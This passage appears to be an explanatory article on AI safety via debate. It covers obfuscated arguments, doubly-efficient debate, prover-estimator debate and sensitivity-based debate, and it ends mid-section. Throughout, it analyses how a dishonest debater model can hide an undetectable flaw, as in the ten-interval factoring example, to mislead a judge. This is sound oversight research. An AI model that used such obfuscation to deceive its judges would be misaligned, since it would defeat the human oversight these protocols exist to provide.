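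The loss is large in terms of complexity classes. With unbounded debaters, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have certificates that may be exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of claims with a written proof of polynomial length that a verifier can check in polynomial time using random coin flips.

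They also concluded that a judge should trust a large argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in a false one. The chance of finding a flaw depends on how many errors it takes to overturn the argument. If a single error among a million steps is enough, 500 random checks have a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. If at least 1% of the steps must be wrong, 500 checks will find an error more than 99% of the time.

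### A liar who does not know where the lie is

The team's rules work much better against a debater who knows which step is false. The debaters are meant to be copies of the same model, so Bob knows what Alice knows and can go straight to the false step. Barnes explained to Filan that Bob loses a small part of his score each time he chooses the next topic, and regains it when the lie is exposed. A dishonest debater who keeps choosing topics to attack a sound argument never regains the lost points.

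In the factoring debate, however, Alice knows that one of her ten claims is false but has no better idea than Bob which one. If Bob questions an earlier copy of her about the seventh interval, the copy can say that the interval contains no factor, and this will be true nine times out of ten. Training a second model to uncover information the first one is hiding does not help locate the flaw, because the first one does not have that information.

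### Other ways for the judge to decide

If nobody can find the flaw, the judge could penalise the debater who alleges one but cannot point to it. That was in effect the team's original rule, and it makes the judge accept that N is prime. The reverse rule would let a debater defeat any argument by claiming that it contains a mistake somewhere, so Alice could defeat Bob's correct proof that N is composite.

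Rejecting all long arguments would stop Alice in the factoring debate, but it would also stop honest debaters who cannot give a short argument. An expert may have solved a physics problem quickly by intuition, but a judge who lacks that intuition needs a justification for every shortcut, which makes the honest argument long. Calling such debates a draw is not much better, because a dishonest debater could avoid losing by making its argument long enough.

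The judge could also ask the debaters how confident they are. In the factoring debate, Alice says that each of her ten intervals is almost certain to contain no factor, while Bob puts the chance at 90%. When Alice instead attacks a correct ten-step proof by Bob, he is almost certain of each step, and she can put the chance that each is correct at 90%. A judge who trusts the more confident debater accepts Alice's false argument in the first debate, while one who trusts the more cautious debater rejects Bob's correct proof in the second. The scoring rule would favour Bob in both debates if the judge could check enough steps. But in the factoring debate the judge checks only one number at the end, and Alice is wrong about that number roughly once in 10³⁰⁸ debates.

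The rules even allow Bob to say that if the first nine intervals contain no factor, the tenth certainly does. This is true, but it does not help him choose an interval, because if p is in one of the first nine, the judge will find nothing wrong with the tenth.

Alternatively, Bob could argue that Alice has deliberately chosen steps that neither of them can check. This might work for factoring, but in physics his suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and he may be unable to justify it to someone who has not. Barnes and Christiano state that the problem arises only if the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

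Cross-examination gives a more precise test for factoring. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the intervals contain a factor of the product. If he chooses the primes the way N's creator did, the copy cannot tell the product from N. If the copy claims to know that all the intervals are empty, Bob reveals a factor. If it admits it does not know, Alice cannot credibly claim to know about N. The test works because Bob can easily create a number together with its factors. It fails for problems where nobody can create solved examples, such as finding an input that a secure cryptographic hash function turns into a string of zeros.

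### Ngo's case for optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in January 2021 that the results were not too discouraging. The physics problems were chosen because they are counterintuitive, and some confuse even people with doctorates in physics. Someone who can solve such a problem one way often cannot assess another approach. Failing to find the flaw is therefore weak evidence about debates on subjects both debaters know well, and experts might learn to refute these arguments after a few weeks of practice.

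Ngo also noted that the debaters could not make empirical predictions. In his view, people argued for thousands of years with little progress outside mathematics, and science advanced quickly once they began testing their ideas against observations. Two debaters who disagree about water jets could predict how far each jet will travel and then turn on the tap to check.

His third objection was to the standard of success. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that could extract everything a model knows. Ngo thought this unrealistic, since even cooperative people cannot put much of what they know into words. Debate was already known to fail on some problems, such as breaking cryptographic functions, so its value depends on how many important questions are like that. It would still be useful if it gave reliable access to only part of what a model knows, particularly for detecting plans whose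 harmful consequences can be checked.

Ngo's first point weakens the evidence from the experiments, but not the logical construction, which depends only on there being statements that the debaters cannot settle. More knowledgeable debaters can settle more statements, but a dishonest one can also choose harder ones, and nobody has established how often important questions allow this. The construction also requires a debater to spread the possible error evenly over many steps, which is easy with the factors of N but may be difficult in subjects where false claims soon contradict each other. Predictions can settle a dispute about water jets, but they are less useful when the only way to test a plan is to carry it out.

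### Doubly-efficient debate

The first remedy with a proof restricts what counts as an argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras presented it in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice, Bob and the judge all receive the same program M in advance. M may be a list of instructions in ordinary language, and each of its steps is either a simple operation or a question to the human-judgment oracle. Alice claims that M outputs "yes" on an input x, and Bob denies it. In the simplest protocol:

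1. Alice writes out every step that M takes on x, with the result.
2. Bob runs M himself and names a step that Alice got wrong.
3. The judge checks that step using the earlier results it depends on, and asks a person if the step is a question of human judgment.

In the debates about circuits, Bob also points to a single faulty gate, but those debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that modest power is enough for the honest debater here. If M takes T steps and its questions to the oracle are l bits long, the honest debater needs O(T log T) time, and the judge needs O(l log T) time and asks people a constant number of questions. These bounds hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited time.

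As with the circuits, if the answer is false, at least one step must be faulty, and Bob can find it by checking Alice's run from beginning to end. An argument made up of a million human judgments therefore takes each debater somewhat more than a million steps, but a person has to make only one of those judgments.

The judge in this protocol must be able to look up individual steps without reading the whole record. If the judge instead reads everything, the debaters can use the halving method from the PSPACE theorem. An honest debater still needs O(T log T) time, but the judge now needs O(S log T), where S is the amount of memory M uses.

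Alice cannot use her ten-interval trick here. If M is the Miller–Rabin test, she has to write out its steps. If M tries every possible divisor up to √N, she has to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, which no feasible debater can do.

In a second version, Alice supplies an argument of her own, and M is the procedure a very patient person would follow to check it line by line. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice proposes a plan for reviewing the existing studies, justifies each part of the plan and carries it out. She can choose the argument, but it must be complete. If she wrote that the third interval contains no factor of N without giving a reason, Bob could dispute that line even if it were true, because a person checking it would not find it justified.

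### When people disagree

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol that Holland and colleagues later examined. It is meant for human judgments that vary at random, so Alice reports probabilities. Suppose one step of the caffeine review is to decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice might report that three quarters of people would see one. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

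If Bob does not object, the debate still needs a yes-or-no answer to continue, and neither debater should be able to choose it. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum exceeds 1. If the result is no larger than Alice's reported probability, the answer is yes. Each number comes from a copy of the debater that does not see the other number, so the result is random if at least one debater is honest.

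Small errors in the reported probabilities can still add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that M is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing each individual probability by at most ε changes the probability that M outputs "yes" by less than K·ε. The judge then needs on the order of K² human judgments, and the honest debater needs O(K²T log T) time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 60% and a false one with probability at most 40%. Repeating the protocol improves both figures.

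The number of human judgments does not grow with T if K stays fixed, but it is very large. For K = 1, the protocol as written requires the judge to collect about 20 million judgments on the disputed step, because the tolerance is only about 0.17 percentage points. A sharper statistical bound would reduce this to about 3.3 million, still far more than the number of steps in most arguments.

K can also be large. If a conclusion requires 100 independent judgments to all be yes, and each is yes with probability 99%, the conclusion holds with probability 37%. Raising each probability to 99.5% raises the result to 61%, so a change of half a percentage point shifts it by 24 points. K is then at least 48, and the judge needs more than 2,000 times as many judgments as for K = 1. Arguments that a single wrong step can overturn, the kind that worried Barnes and Christiano, therefore also need the most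 judgments to check when human judgment is noisy. In the worst case K is proportional to T, and the protocol saves the judge no work.

The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues does not protect against another kind of error, mistakes that most people share. It allows for disagreement among people, but it treats the distribution of their answers as the truth. It also assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately how people would answer every question in the argument.

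### The price of writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate reduces the judge's work but not the debaters'. The debaters still have to write out the complete argument in steps that people could check, which is possible only if such an argument exists and is short enough. The theorem therefore covers the same problems that Barnes and Christiano thought bounded debaters could solve, but with far fewer human judgments when K is small.

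This is a serious restriction if a model's knowledge rests on reasons that are hard to spell out. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb a model uses because it worked throughout its training. A complete justification might have to cover all the training examples, most of which the model can no longer recall individually. An argument that people could check would be too long for the model to write, even though its own reasoning may take only a few steps.

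Recursion reduces how much a debater has to write, but it does not solve the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose that a model has an argument of 1,000 steps that are too advanced for people to judge, and that each step can be expanded into 1,000 steps that people can judge. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If Alice writes only the short argument and then expands the one step that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. But she can now fill the short argument with claims that neither debater can settle, as she did with the ten intervals, and Bob again has to guess which one to dispute. In July 2026, *How to Avoid Debate* still cited obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate. The debate protocols of 2025 and 2026 that avoid writing everything out do so only for arguments that a few small errors cannot overturn.

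## Prover-estimator debate: an opponent who only estimates

Bob loses the factoring debate because he has to name the interval that contains a factor of N and cannot find it. Prover-estimator debate drops this requirement. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the protocol in plain terms when the first preprint appeared in June. The preprint's main theorem relied on a faulty definition, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun corrected in July 2026.

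### The rules

In the corrected version, everyone knows the question, the number of rounds d, the number of subclaims q in each split, and a factor ρ by which the stakes grow. Alice first answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted source of randomness then draws yes or no with Bob's probability, and Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer. Each round proceeds as follows:

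1. Alice says whether Bob's probability p for the current claim is too low, too high or right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. A simple rule, which everyone accepts in advance, works out the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to each of the 2^q ways in which the subclaims could be true or false.
4. The random source draws one of these combinations with Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a result m, which is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. If Alice said "too low", she receives m − p times the stake. If she said "too high", she receives p − m times the stake.
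5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's overall probability for that subclaim.

After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and their answer replaces m in a final payment. A fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the piece of the argument the person needs, so Alice cannot adapt it to the dispute. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stake starts at 1/ρ^d and grows by a factor of ρ each round, so the final stake is 1.

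The payment in step 4 tests whether Bob contradicts himself. On average, m equals the claim's probability as implied by Bob's estimates for the subclaims. Alice profits if this probability differs from p and she predicted the direction of the difference.

### One flaw among ten subclaims

Suppose Alice claims that N is prime, although it is the product of two secret primes. Let q be 10, ρ be 2 and d be 3, and suppose three rounds are enough to reach a claim that a person can check. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and says the probability that N is prime is 0. Alice is then certain to lose the opening draw and receives nothing.

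Alice now divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob replies that exactly one of these claims is false and that each is equally likely to be it. This gives each interval a 90% chance of being empty. In every combination that Bob considers possible, N is composite, so m is 0. That agrees with his first estimate, and Alice again receives nothing.

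Alice picks an interval and divides it into ten parts. Bob says there is a 90% chance that all ten are empty and a 10% chance that exactly one contains a factor, which makes each part 99% likely to be empty. In the third round, that likelihood rises to 99.9%. Bob's estimates are consistent from round to round, so Alice gains nothing from the checks on average.

If she has only been guessing, the last interval contains a factor one time in 1,000. When she says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other case, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the signs, and the average is still zero. If she had truthfully answered that N is composite, she would have gained 1/16 from the opening draw alone.

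Bob never finds the flaw, but he has to know what Alice knows. Suppose the debate has only one round, and Alice has reason to think there is a 20% chance that the first interval contains the factor, while Bob still says 10%. She picks that interval and says that his 90% probability of it not containing the factor is too high. She gains 0.9 one time in five and loses 0.1 otherwise, so she gains 0.1 on average by pointing out a possible flaw in her own argument.

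A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the two should be the same or similar models, and that Bob should have access to Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Why an honest answer pays

The protocol also has to reward Alice for a true answer when Bob lies. Suppose the right answer is yes, Alice says yes, and Bob says the probability is only 60%. This reduces his loss on the opening draw by 0.4/16 = 0.025. Alice says his estimate is too low. If he now gives truthful probabilities for the subclaims, they imply a probability of 100%, and he loses 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05 to her.

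To avoid this, Bob's estimates for the subclaims must also imply 60%, so at least one of them must be wrong. How wrong depends on the argument. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. With ρ = 2, Bob must be off by at least 20 percentage points on some subclaim. Alice picks the subclaim where his estimate is furthest off and says whether it is too high or too low.

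| Claim under discussion | Bob's smallest possible error | Stake | Cost of returning to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.4 | 1/8 | 0.05 |
| First subclaim | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| Second subclaim | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| Third subclaim, judged by a person | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Bob can at best halve his error in each round, while the stake doubles. He therefore loses 0.05 whenever he returns to the truth, which is twice what the lie saved him. If he has not returned to the truth by the end, the person's judgment forces him to take the loss then.

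The completeness theorem generalises this calculation. If Alice's splits are ρ-stable and she can answer every subclaim correctly, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average over the random draws, however much computing power Bob has. If each condition holds for at least a fraction 1 − γ of the questions, the bound applies to at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

### The mistake in the first version

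The 2025 preprint measured stability using Bob's conditional probability for each subclaim, given the answers already drawn for the earlier ones. It counted a split as stable if small errors in all of these probabilities led to an even smaller error in the conclusion. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, Bob believes each subclaim with probability 90% and should therefore believe the main claim with probability 95%.

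Bob can escape this condition by correlating his doubts about the subclaims. For example, suppose the main claim is true if and only if at least two of its three subclaims are true, and all three are in fact true. Bob assigns a probability of 85% to all three being true and 5% to each of the three cases in which exactly two are false. He then gives each subclaim a probability of 90% but the main claim only 85%, so he is off by 10 points on each subclaim and 15 on the main claim.

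Bob's conditional probabilities are much further off. When the first subclaim is drawn as false, he gives the second only a 50% chance of being true. The old definition did not count such a Bob as close to the truth, so it did not limit how far he could mislead about the main claim. But Alice can exploit only his average error on any one subclaim, which is 10 points.

The corrected definition uses the overall, or marginal, probability of each subclaim and lets the subclaims depend on each other in any way. For the two-out-of-three example, ρ is 1.5. If some combination of errors can overturn the conclusion, ρ is at least 1, because Bob can put all his doubt on that combination. In query complexity, the same quantity is called fractional block sensitivity.

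The correction also changes what independent evidence can do. Using the old definition, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that an argument can be made stable if enough independent evidence supports each claim that people judge at the end. Their construction takes majority votes over the evidence, following an error-correction method of John von Neumann's. Under the new definition, a majority vote over m true pieces of evidence, with m odd, has ρ = 2m/(m + 1), which is 1.5 for three pieces and 1.98 for 99. The vote keeps ρ below 2, but adding evidence cannot shrink the error, because Bob may claim that independent pieces of evidence are likely to fail together.

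### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

Bob's best estimates for the ten intervals were obvious, but the soundness proof has to construct estimates for him for any argument Alice might make, including one whose subclaims neither of them can settle. The proof treats each way Alice could make money as a test of Bob's probabilities. In outcome indistinguishability terms, Alice is the examiner with limited computing power, and Bob is the predictor that has to pass her tests.

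A test takes a question, a combination of answers and Bob's distribution, and returns a score between −1 and 1. It exposes Bob if, averaged over the questions, its score for the true combination differs by at least δ from its score for a combination drawn with his probabilities. The construction starts with the same probability for all 2^q combinations on every question. If some test built from Alice's moves exposes Bob, the construction adds a small multiple of each combination's score to its probability if the true combinations score higher on average than Bob's draws, and subtracts it if they score lower. It then replaces the result with the nearest valid distribution and checks whether any test still exposes Bob.

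This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving predictions in response to a sequence of objections. In the one-round example, Alice's hunch about the first interval is a test that gives her an advantage of 0.1 over Bob. Corrections raise the probability Bob assigns to a factor being in that interval until the hunch no longer gives Alice a noticeable advantage.

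The number of corrections is limited. A standard theorem shows that, over T corrections, the tests expose Bob by at most 3·√(2^q/T) on average. Since each test exposes him by at least δ, T cannot exceed 9·2^q/δ². With ten subclaims and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 92 million. It does not depend on how hard the subclaims are, because Bob only has to match what Alice can detect, even though he may have no hope of working out which interval contains the factor.

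Once no test exposes him by δ, Alice can make less than 2δ per round on average. Part of this bound covers the consistency check, and the rest covers her choice of subclaim and her statement about the direction of Bob's error. The opening draw also agrees with her answer about as often as the truth does. The soundness theorem adds up these gains. For every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob against whom

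Alice's average payoff < Pr[Alice's answer is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Bob's strategy fits in a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question and each gate may also call Alice's strategy. The factor d²/η² arises because the proof splits the allowance η across about 2d gains. The three factors of 2^q come from the number of corrections, running each test on every combination, and writing out the whole distribution.

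An honest Alice whose arguments are stable therefore earns the full 1/ρ^(d+1), while one who is wrong on 20% of questions earns at most 80% of that plus η. The argument from intervals is unstable, but soundness does not depend on stability, so Alice cannot gain by choosing a bad argument. In the earlier debates, an undetectable flaw protected her because Bob had to locate it. Here such a flaw does not help her, because she must locate Bob's errors and knows no better than he does where the flaw is.

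### How large Bob has to be

The difference between honest and dishonest payoffs is visible only if η is well below 1/ρ^(d+1). In the example with q = 10, ρ = 2 and d = 3, setting η to a tenth of that value gives about 2.5·10¹⁵ gates for each bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. Checking all of Alice's final subclaims would be far easier, since her fully expanded argument has only 1,000 of them.

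Bob's circuit is smaller than the number of final subclaims only for much deeper arguments. With η set this way, each further round multiplies the circuit's size by about ρ², which is 4 here, and the number of final subclaims by q, which is 10. For a question of 1,000 bits, the bound on the circuit's size is first below the number of final subclaims at 48 rounds, when there are 10⁴⁸ of them. Nobody could use circuits of this size, so the theorem is only a statement about growth rates. Bob's circuit grows more slowly than the number of final subclaims only when ρ² is smaller than q.

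The number of subclaims per split, q, must also stay fixed as questions get longer. Doubling q from 10 to 20 multiplies the factor 2^(3q) by about a billion. A majority vote over 99 published studies in one step would make this factor about 10⁸⁹. Alice would have to break the vote into many small steps, which would add rounds and reduce the payoff for honesty.

### True arguments that earn too little

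Now suppose N is prime, and Alice supports this claim with the same ten intervals. All her subclaims are true, and she can answer each one correctly. A dishonest Bob gives the same estimates as before: 0% for N being prime, then 90%, 99% and 99.9% for the subclaims she picks. Again the opening draw gives her nothing and the consistency checks average zero. At the end a person confirms that the last interval is empty, and Alice receives 0.001, less than a sixtieth of the 1/16 that an honest Alice is supposed to get.

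One false subclaim out of ten is enough to overturn her conclusion, so the split has ρ = 10. The rules could allow for this by letting the stakes grow tenfold each round. But the guaranteed payoff would then fall to 1/10,000 in a debate about only 1,000 final subclaims, and the protocol would have no advantage over searching them all.

Alice can avoid the problem for prime numbers by using a different argument, since short proofs of primality exist. It is unclear how often she can do so in general. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious the obfuscated arguments problem is. In her view, the protocol does not solve the examples that first illustrated the problem. Judges could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was telling honest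 long arguments from dishonest ones. Irving agreed with her.

Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, the problem may be rare in practice. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for many claims, or debaters may usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. The people in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, someone may find a protocol that recognises when debaters would have spotted a flaw if there were one. A mathematician can often see at once that a proposed lemma is wrong, even if the full proof is long and a single error would ruin it. Such a protocol could accept the mathematician's proof and still reject the argument about intervals.

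Stability is not enough by itself, because Alice must also be able to answer her own subclaims. Irving pointed out that without this second condition, one could make arguments stable artificially by extending the problem to a low-degree polynomial, as in sumcheck. An error would then spread to almost every point, which provides plenty of evidence against it, but Alice might be unable to compute the values at those points.

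One possible compromise is to ask for formal, machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and to use prover-estimator debate for empirical ones. This would help only if important questions divide cleanly into the two kinds. To test how common stable arguments are, Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, proposed using questions such as whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters would see the textbook's proof but the judge would not, so the debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like for such questions.

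### Right on average, against an Alice who moves first

The soundness theorem averages over questions. Bob's estimates may be badly wrong about a particular question, as long as Alice cannot identify such questions well enough to gain from them. She may therefore lie successfully on one question even though lying does not benefit her on average. The protocol produces a payoff rather than a verdict on the question, and that payoff depends on random draws and may be positive after a lie.

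Training supervisors can still learn something from Alice's average payoff. Against a best-responding Bob, it reaches about 1/ρ^(d+1) only if she is usually right. If it stays lower, she may be lying, or she may know the right answers but have no stable arguments for them, and the payoff alone does not show which. This threshold shrinks quickly with depth: with ρ = 2 and ten rounds, it is 1/2,048, while the final judgment can move the payoff by almost a full point.

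The protocol rewards honesty at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to the strategy that does best when Bob gives his best reply to it. Suppose nearly all questions have stable arguments whose subclaims Alice can answer. If η and the players' departures from optimal play are both at most about ε/ρ^(d+1), then Alice is wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of the questions. With ε = 1%, she answers more than 95% of the questions correctly.

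In doubly-efficient debate, the honest strategy is fixed in advance and works against every opponent. Bob has no such strategy in prover-estimator debate, because his estimates are corrected based on what this particular Alice can detect. If she later learns to recognise which intervals are suspicious, she can exploit estimates that used to be safe. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) treats both the averaging and the dependence on Alice's strategy as weaknesses, and argues that training is more stable when honesty is the best strategy against any opponent. A developer who uses prover-estimator debate would have to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply.

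### A strategy that exists and a strategy that training finds

Each correction in the descent compares Bob's estimates with the true answers to the subclaims. Where Alice has obfuscated her argument, nobody has those answers, and computing them may take exponential time. The descent therefore proves that a suitable circuit exists, but it is not a feasible training procedure for finding one. Similarly, for every N there is a tiny circuit that prints its factors, but knowing this does not help anyone factor N.

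Pfau suggested that proving a small circuit for Bob exists might be too weak a result to matter in practice. In real training, Bob would receive only his payoffs. He might still learn good estimates from them, as models learn many things without a theorem to show they can, but the proof doesn't guarantee that he will.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied the general question of what debaters can learn from a judge. They note that earlier theory mostly analysed debates in which the debaters know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters know only a class of possible judges that includes the real one. Questions arrive one at a time. For each question, a Proposer suggests an answer and argues for it, a Responder argues against it, and the judge announces which answer the transcript supports. The debaters never see the right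 answer, and the aim is to propose as few wrong answers as possible.

The first difficulty is deciding what to reward. In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and the Proposer can open with either of two arguments. One leads the judge to announce the right answer whatever the Responder does, and the other leads the judge to announce whichever answer the Responder names. The Proposer does not know which is which. It starts with a random answer and a random argument, and tries a new pair only when it loses.

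Suppose the Responder tries to lose as few rounds as possible in the worst case. A Proposer with the right answer and the decisive argument always wins, so in the worst case the Responder loses every round, whatever it does. Every strategy is then optimal by this standard, including always conceding. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the argument that settles nothing. It then wins every round against a Responder that always concedes, and never corrects itself. Over 1,000 rounds, this produces at least 250 mistakes on average, although the Proposer loses at most 1.5 rounds on average.

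Lechner and colleagues propose judging the Responder by its regret, which here means the number of losses it could have avoided. The Responder must then attack every answer it can defeat, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5. More generally, they prove that the number of mistakes never exceeds the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

Even this objective can allow failure. In a second example, the judge reveals the right answer to a special question e whatever the debaters argue, so they could learn it after one round. On all other questions the right answer is "no", but the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments the judge will accept, and it learns nothing from one question about the next. These questions alone can force a regret of half the rounds. A Proposer that guesses at random on e forever has no greater worst-case regret, so it counts as optimal even though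 it may be wrong half the time, while debaters that cooperate to learn the answers make at most one mistake.

Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to investigate cooperative debaters. But a competitive Proposer that remembers the judge's verdict on e is also optimal by the same standard, and it too makes at most one mistake. The example therefore shows that worst-case regret does not always identify a good learner, rather than that opposed debaters cannot learn.

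Lechner and colleagues found the exact minimum number of mistakes for cooperative debaters that use no randomness. They call it the debate learning dimension and define it with a tree of all possible debates and verdicts. Each point in the tree records how many mistakes the debaters would have made under each answer still possible. This is necessary because the debaters never see the right answers and can only infer them from the verdicts.

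Learning is also fragile when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge may give k wrong verdicts, then for some classes of judges with debate learning dimension d, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to k·d. The proof uses an example with 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is "no" and the judge always says so, or the answer is "yes" and exactly one argument gets the judge to say it. A judge who wrongly says "no" the first k times that this argument comes up forces the debaters to try every argument more than k times. For d = 10 and k = 5, the proof gives about 50 expected mistakes, compared with at most 10 when the judge is reliable.

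Ordinary online learning, in which the learner sees a label after each guess, tolerates errors much better: k wrong labels add about k mistakes, plus a term that grows with the square root of k. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy for cooperative debaters whose expected number of mistakes is at most 16·k·d, so k·d is the right order of magnitude.

These results do not transfer directly to prover-estimator debate, because in their model the judge returns a single yes-or-no verdict instead of scoring probabilities, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Nobody has yet proved that an estimator with limited computing power, trained on the rewards of prover-estimator debate, will learn the probabilities that the soundness theorem requires.

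Human error is also a problem for Bob, even when he estimates well. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, imagined judges who always rate negative-sounding claims as improbable. Alice could choose subclaims that lead the judges to contradict themselves. Bob would then have to either disagree with the judges or be inconsistent, and Alice could benefit either way. Irving answered that such a bias would already corrupt the result if people judged every branch of the argument, and that debate only makes that process faster. He thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error, but considered the problem a big one.

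## Sensitivity-based debate and its matching lower bound

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to estimate the subclaims about as well as Alice could. Li and colleagues give him an easier job in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice answers every subclaim, and Bob picks one at random for the next round. The probability of picking each subclaim depends only on how the conclusion follows from the subclaims, so Bob doesn't need to know anything about the subject. He sets these probabilities using ρ, the number that measures stability in prover-estimator debate and that complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity.

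### Measuring how well an error can hide

Suppose Alice splits a claim into q subclaims and answers yes or no to each. An agreed rule turns her answers into a conclusion. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing her answers to exactly those subclaims reverses the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0, so that for each subclaim the weights of the blocks that contain it sum to at most 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total these weights can reach:

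ρ = max Σ w_B, summed over all sensitive blocks B.

Dividing the weights by their total gives a probability distribution over blocks. The lie that is hardest to detect is for Alice to draw a block from this distribution and answer wrongly exactly on that block. Her conclusion is then always wrong, but each subclaim is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ.

The same number also measures how hard it is to search for a lie. Give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of at least 0, so that the weights inside every sensitive block sum to at least 1. The smallest total these weights can reach is again ρ:

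ρ = min Σ tᵢ, summed over all subclaims i.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the maximum as a packing number and the minimum as a hitting number, because weight on the subclaims has to hit every block. A packing can never outweigh a hitting, since

Σ w_B ≤ Σ w_B·(sum of tᵢ over i in B) = Σ tᵢ·(sum of w_B over blocks containing i) ≤ Σ tᵢ.

The two linear programs are duals, as *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) notes, so their best values are equal.

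Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If her conclusion is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she wrongly counted in favour. That is a quarter of the papers she counted, so ρ = (2/3)/(1/6) = 4. With 99 papers, 17 of her 66 would have to be wrong, which gives a ρ of 66/17, just under 4. The table compares this with other arguments that have 99 subclaims:

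| Rule | Alice's yes answers | Errors needed to overturn her conclusion | ρ | Chance that one random check of a yes answer finds an error, if her conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 | 50 | 1.98 | at least 51% |
| Majority | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| Majority | 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| All must be true (AND) | 99 | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |

When 66 papers are in favour, a single error is easy to miss but doesn't change the majority. Under the AND rule, one error overturns the conclusion, and it could be in any of the 99 papers. Random checks also save work in the majority case. A checker would have to confirm 50 papers to be certain of the majority, but 16 random checks have a 99% chance of exposing a false majority claim.

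An AND is sensitive only when Alice's conclusion is yes. If she says the claim is false because the 40th subclaim is false, that subclaim is the only sensitive block, and ρ is 1. But she has to know which subclaim to name. If N is composite and she can't say which interval contains a factor, she needs a different argument, such as the Miller–Rabin test.

Bob should sometimes check some subclaims more often than others. Suppose a conclusion requires subclaim 1 and at least two of subclaims 2, 3 and 4, and Alice says all four are true. An error in subclaim 1 is enough to overturn the conclusion, so its weight t₁ is 1, while the others each have weight 1/2. The weights total 2.5, so Bob should pick subclaim 1 with probability 40% and each of the others with probability 20%. If the conclusion is false, he then finds an error with probability at least 40%. Picking all four equally often would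 guarantee only 25%.

### A round of the debate

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the number of rounds d and a limit on ρ. Alice answers the original question, and each round then proceeds as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one. She loses at once if the rule applied to these answers contradicts her answer to the claim.
2. Bob works out the sensitivity of her split. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
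3. Otherwise Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/Σt, and the next round is about Alice's answer to it.

After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's. The rule can also reject a split if people can't easily see that the subclaims settle the claim.

A dishonest Bob might falsely object that a split is too sensitive. The judge can require him to support it with a list of sensitive blocks and their weights. The objection is correct if the weights obey the constraint and add up to more than the limit, so the judge only has to check the sums.

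In the factoring debate, Alice's split into ten intervals has ρ = 10. If the limit is 4, Bob objects and wins without looking for the factor. He would also win if N were prime and Alice had no better argument, so this protocol, like prover-estimator debate, can reject a true claim.

### Catching a false claim

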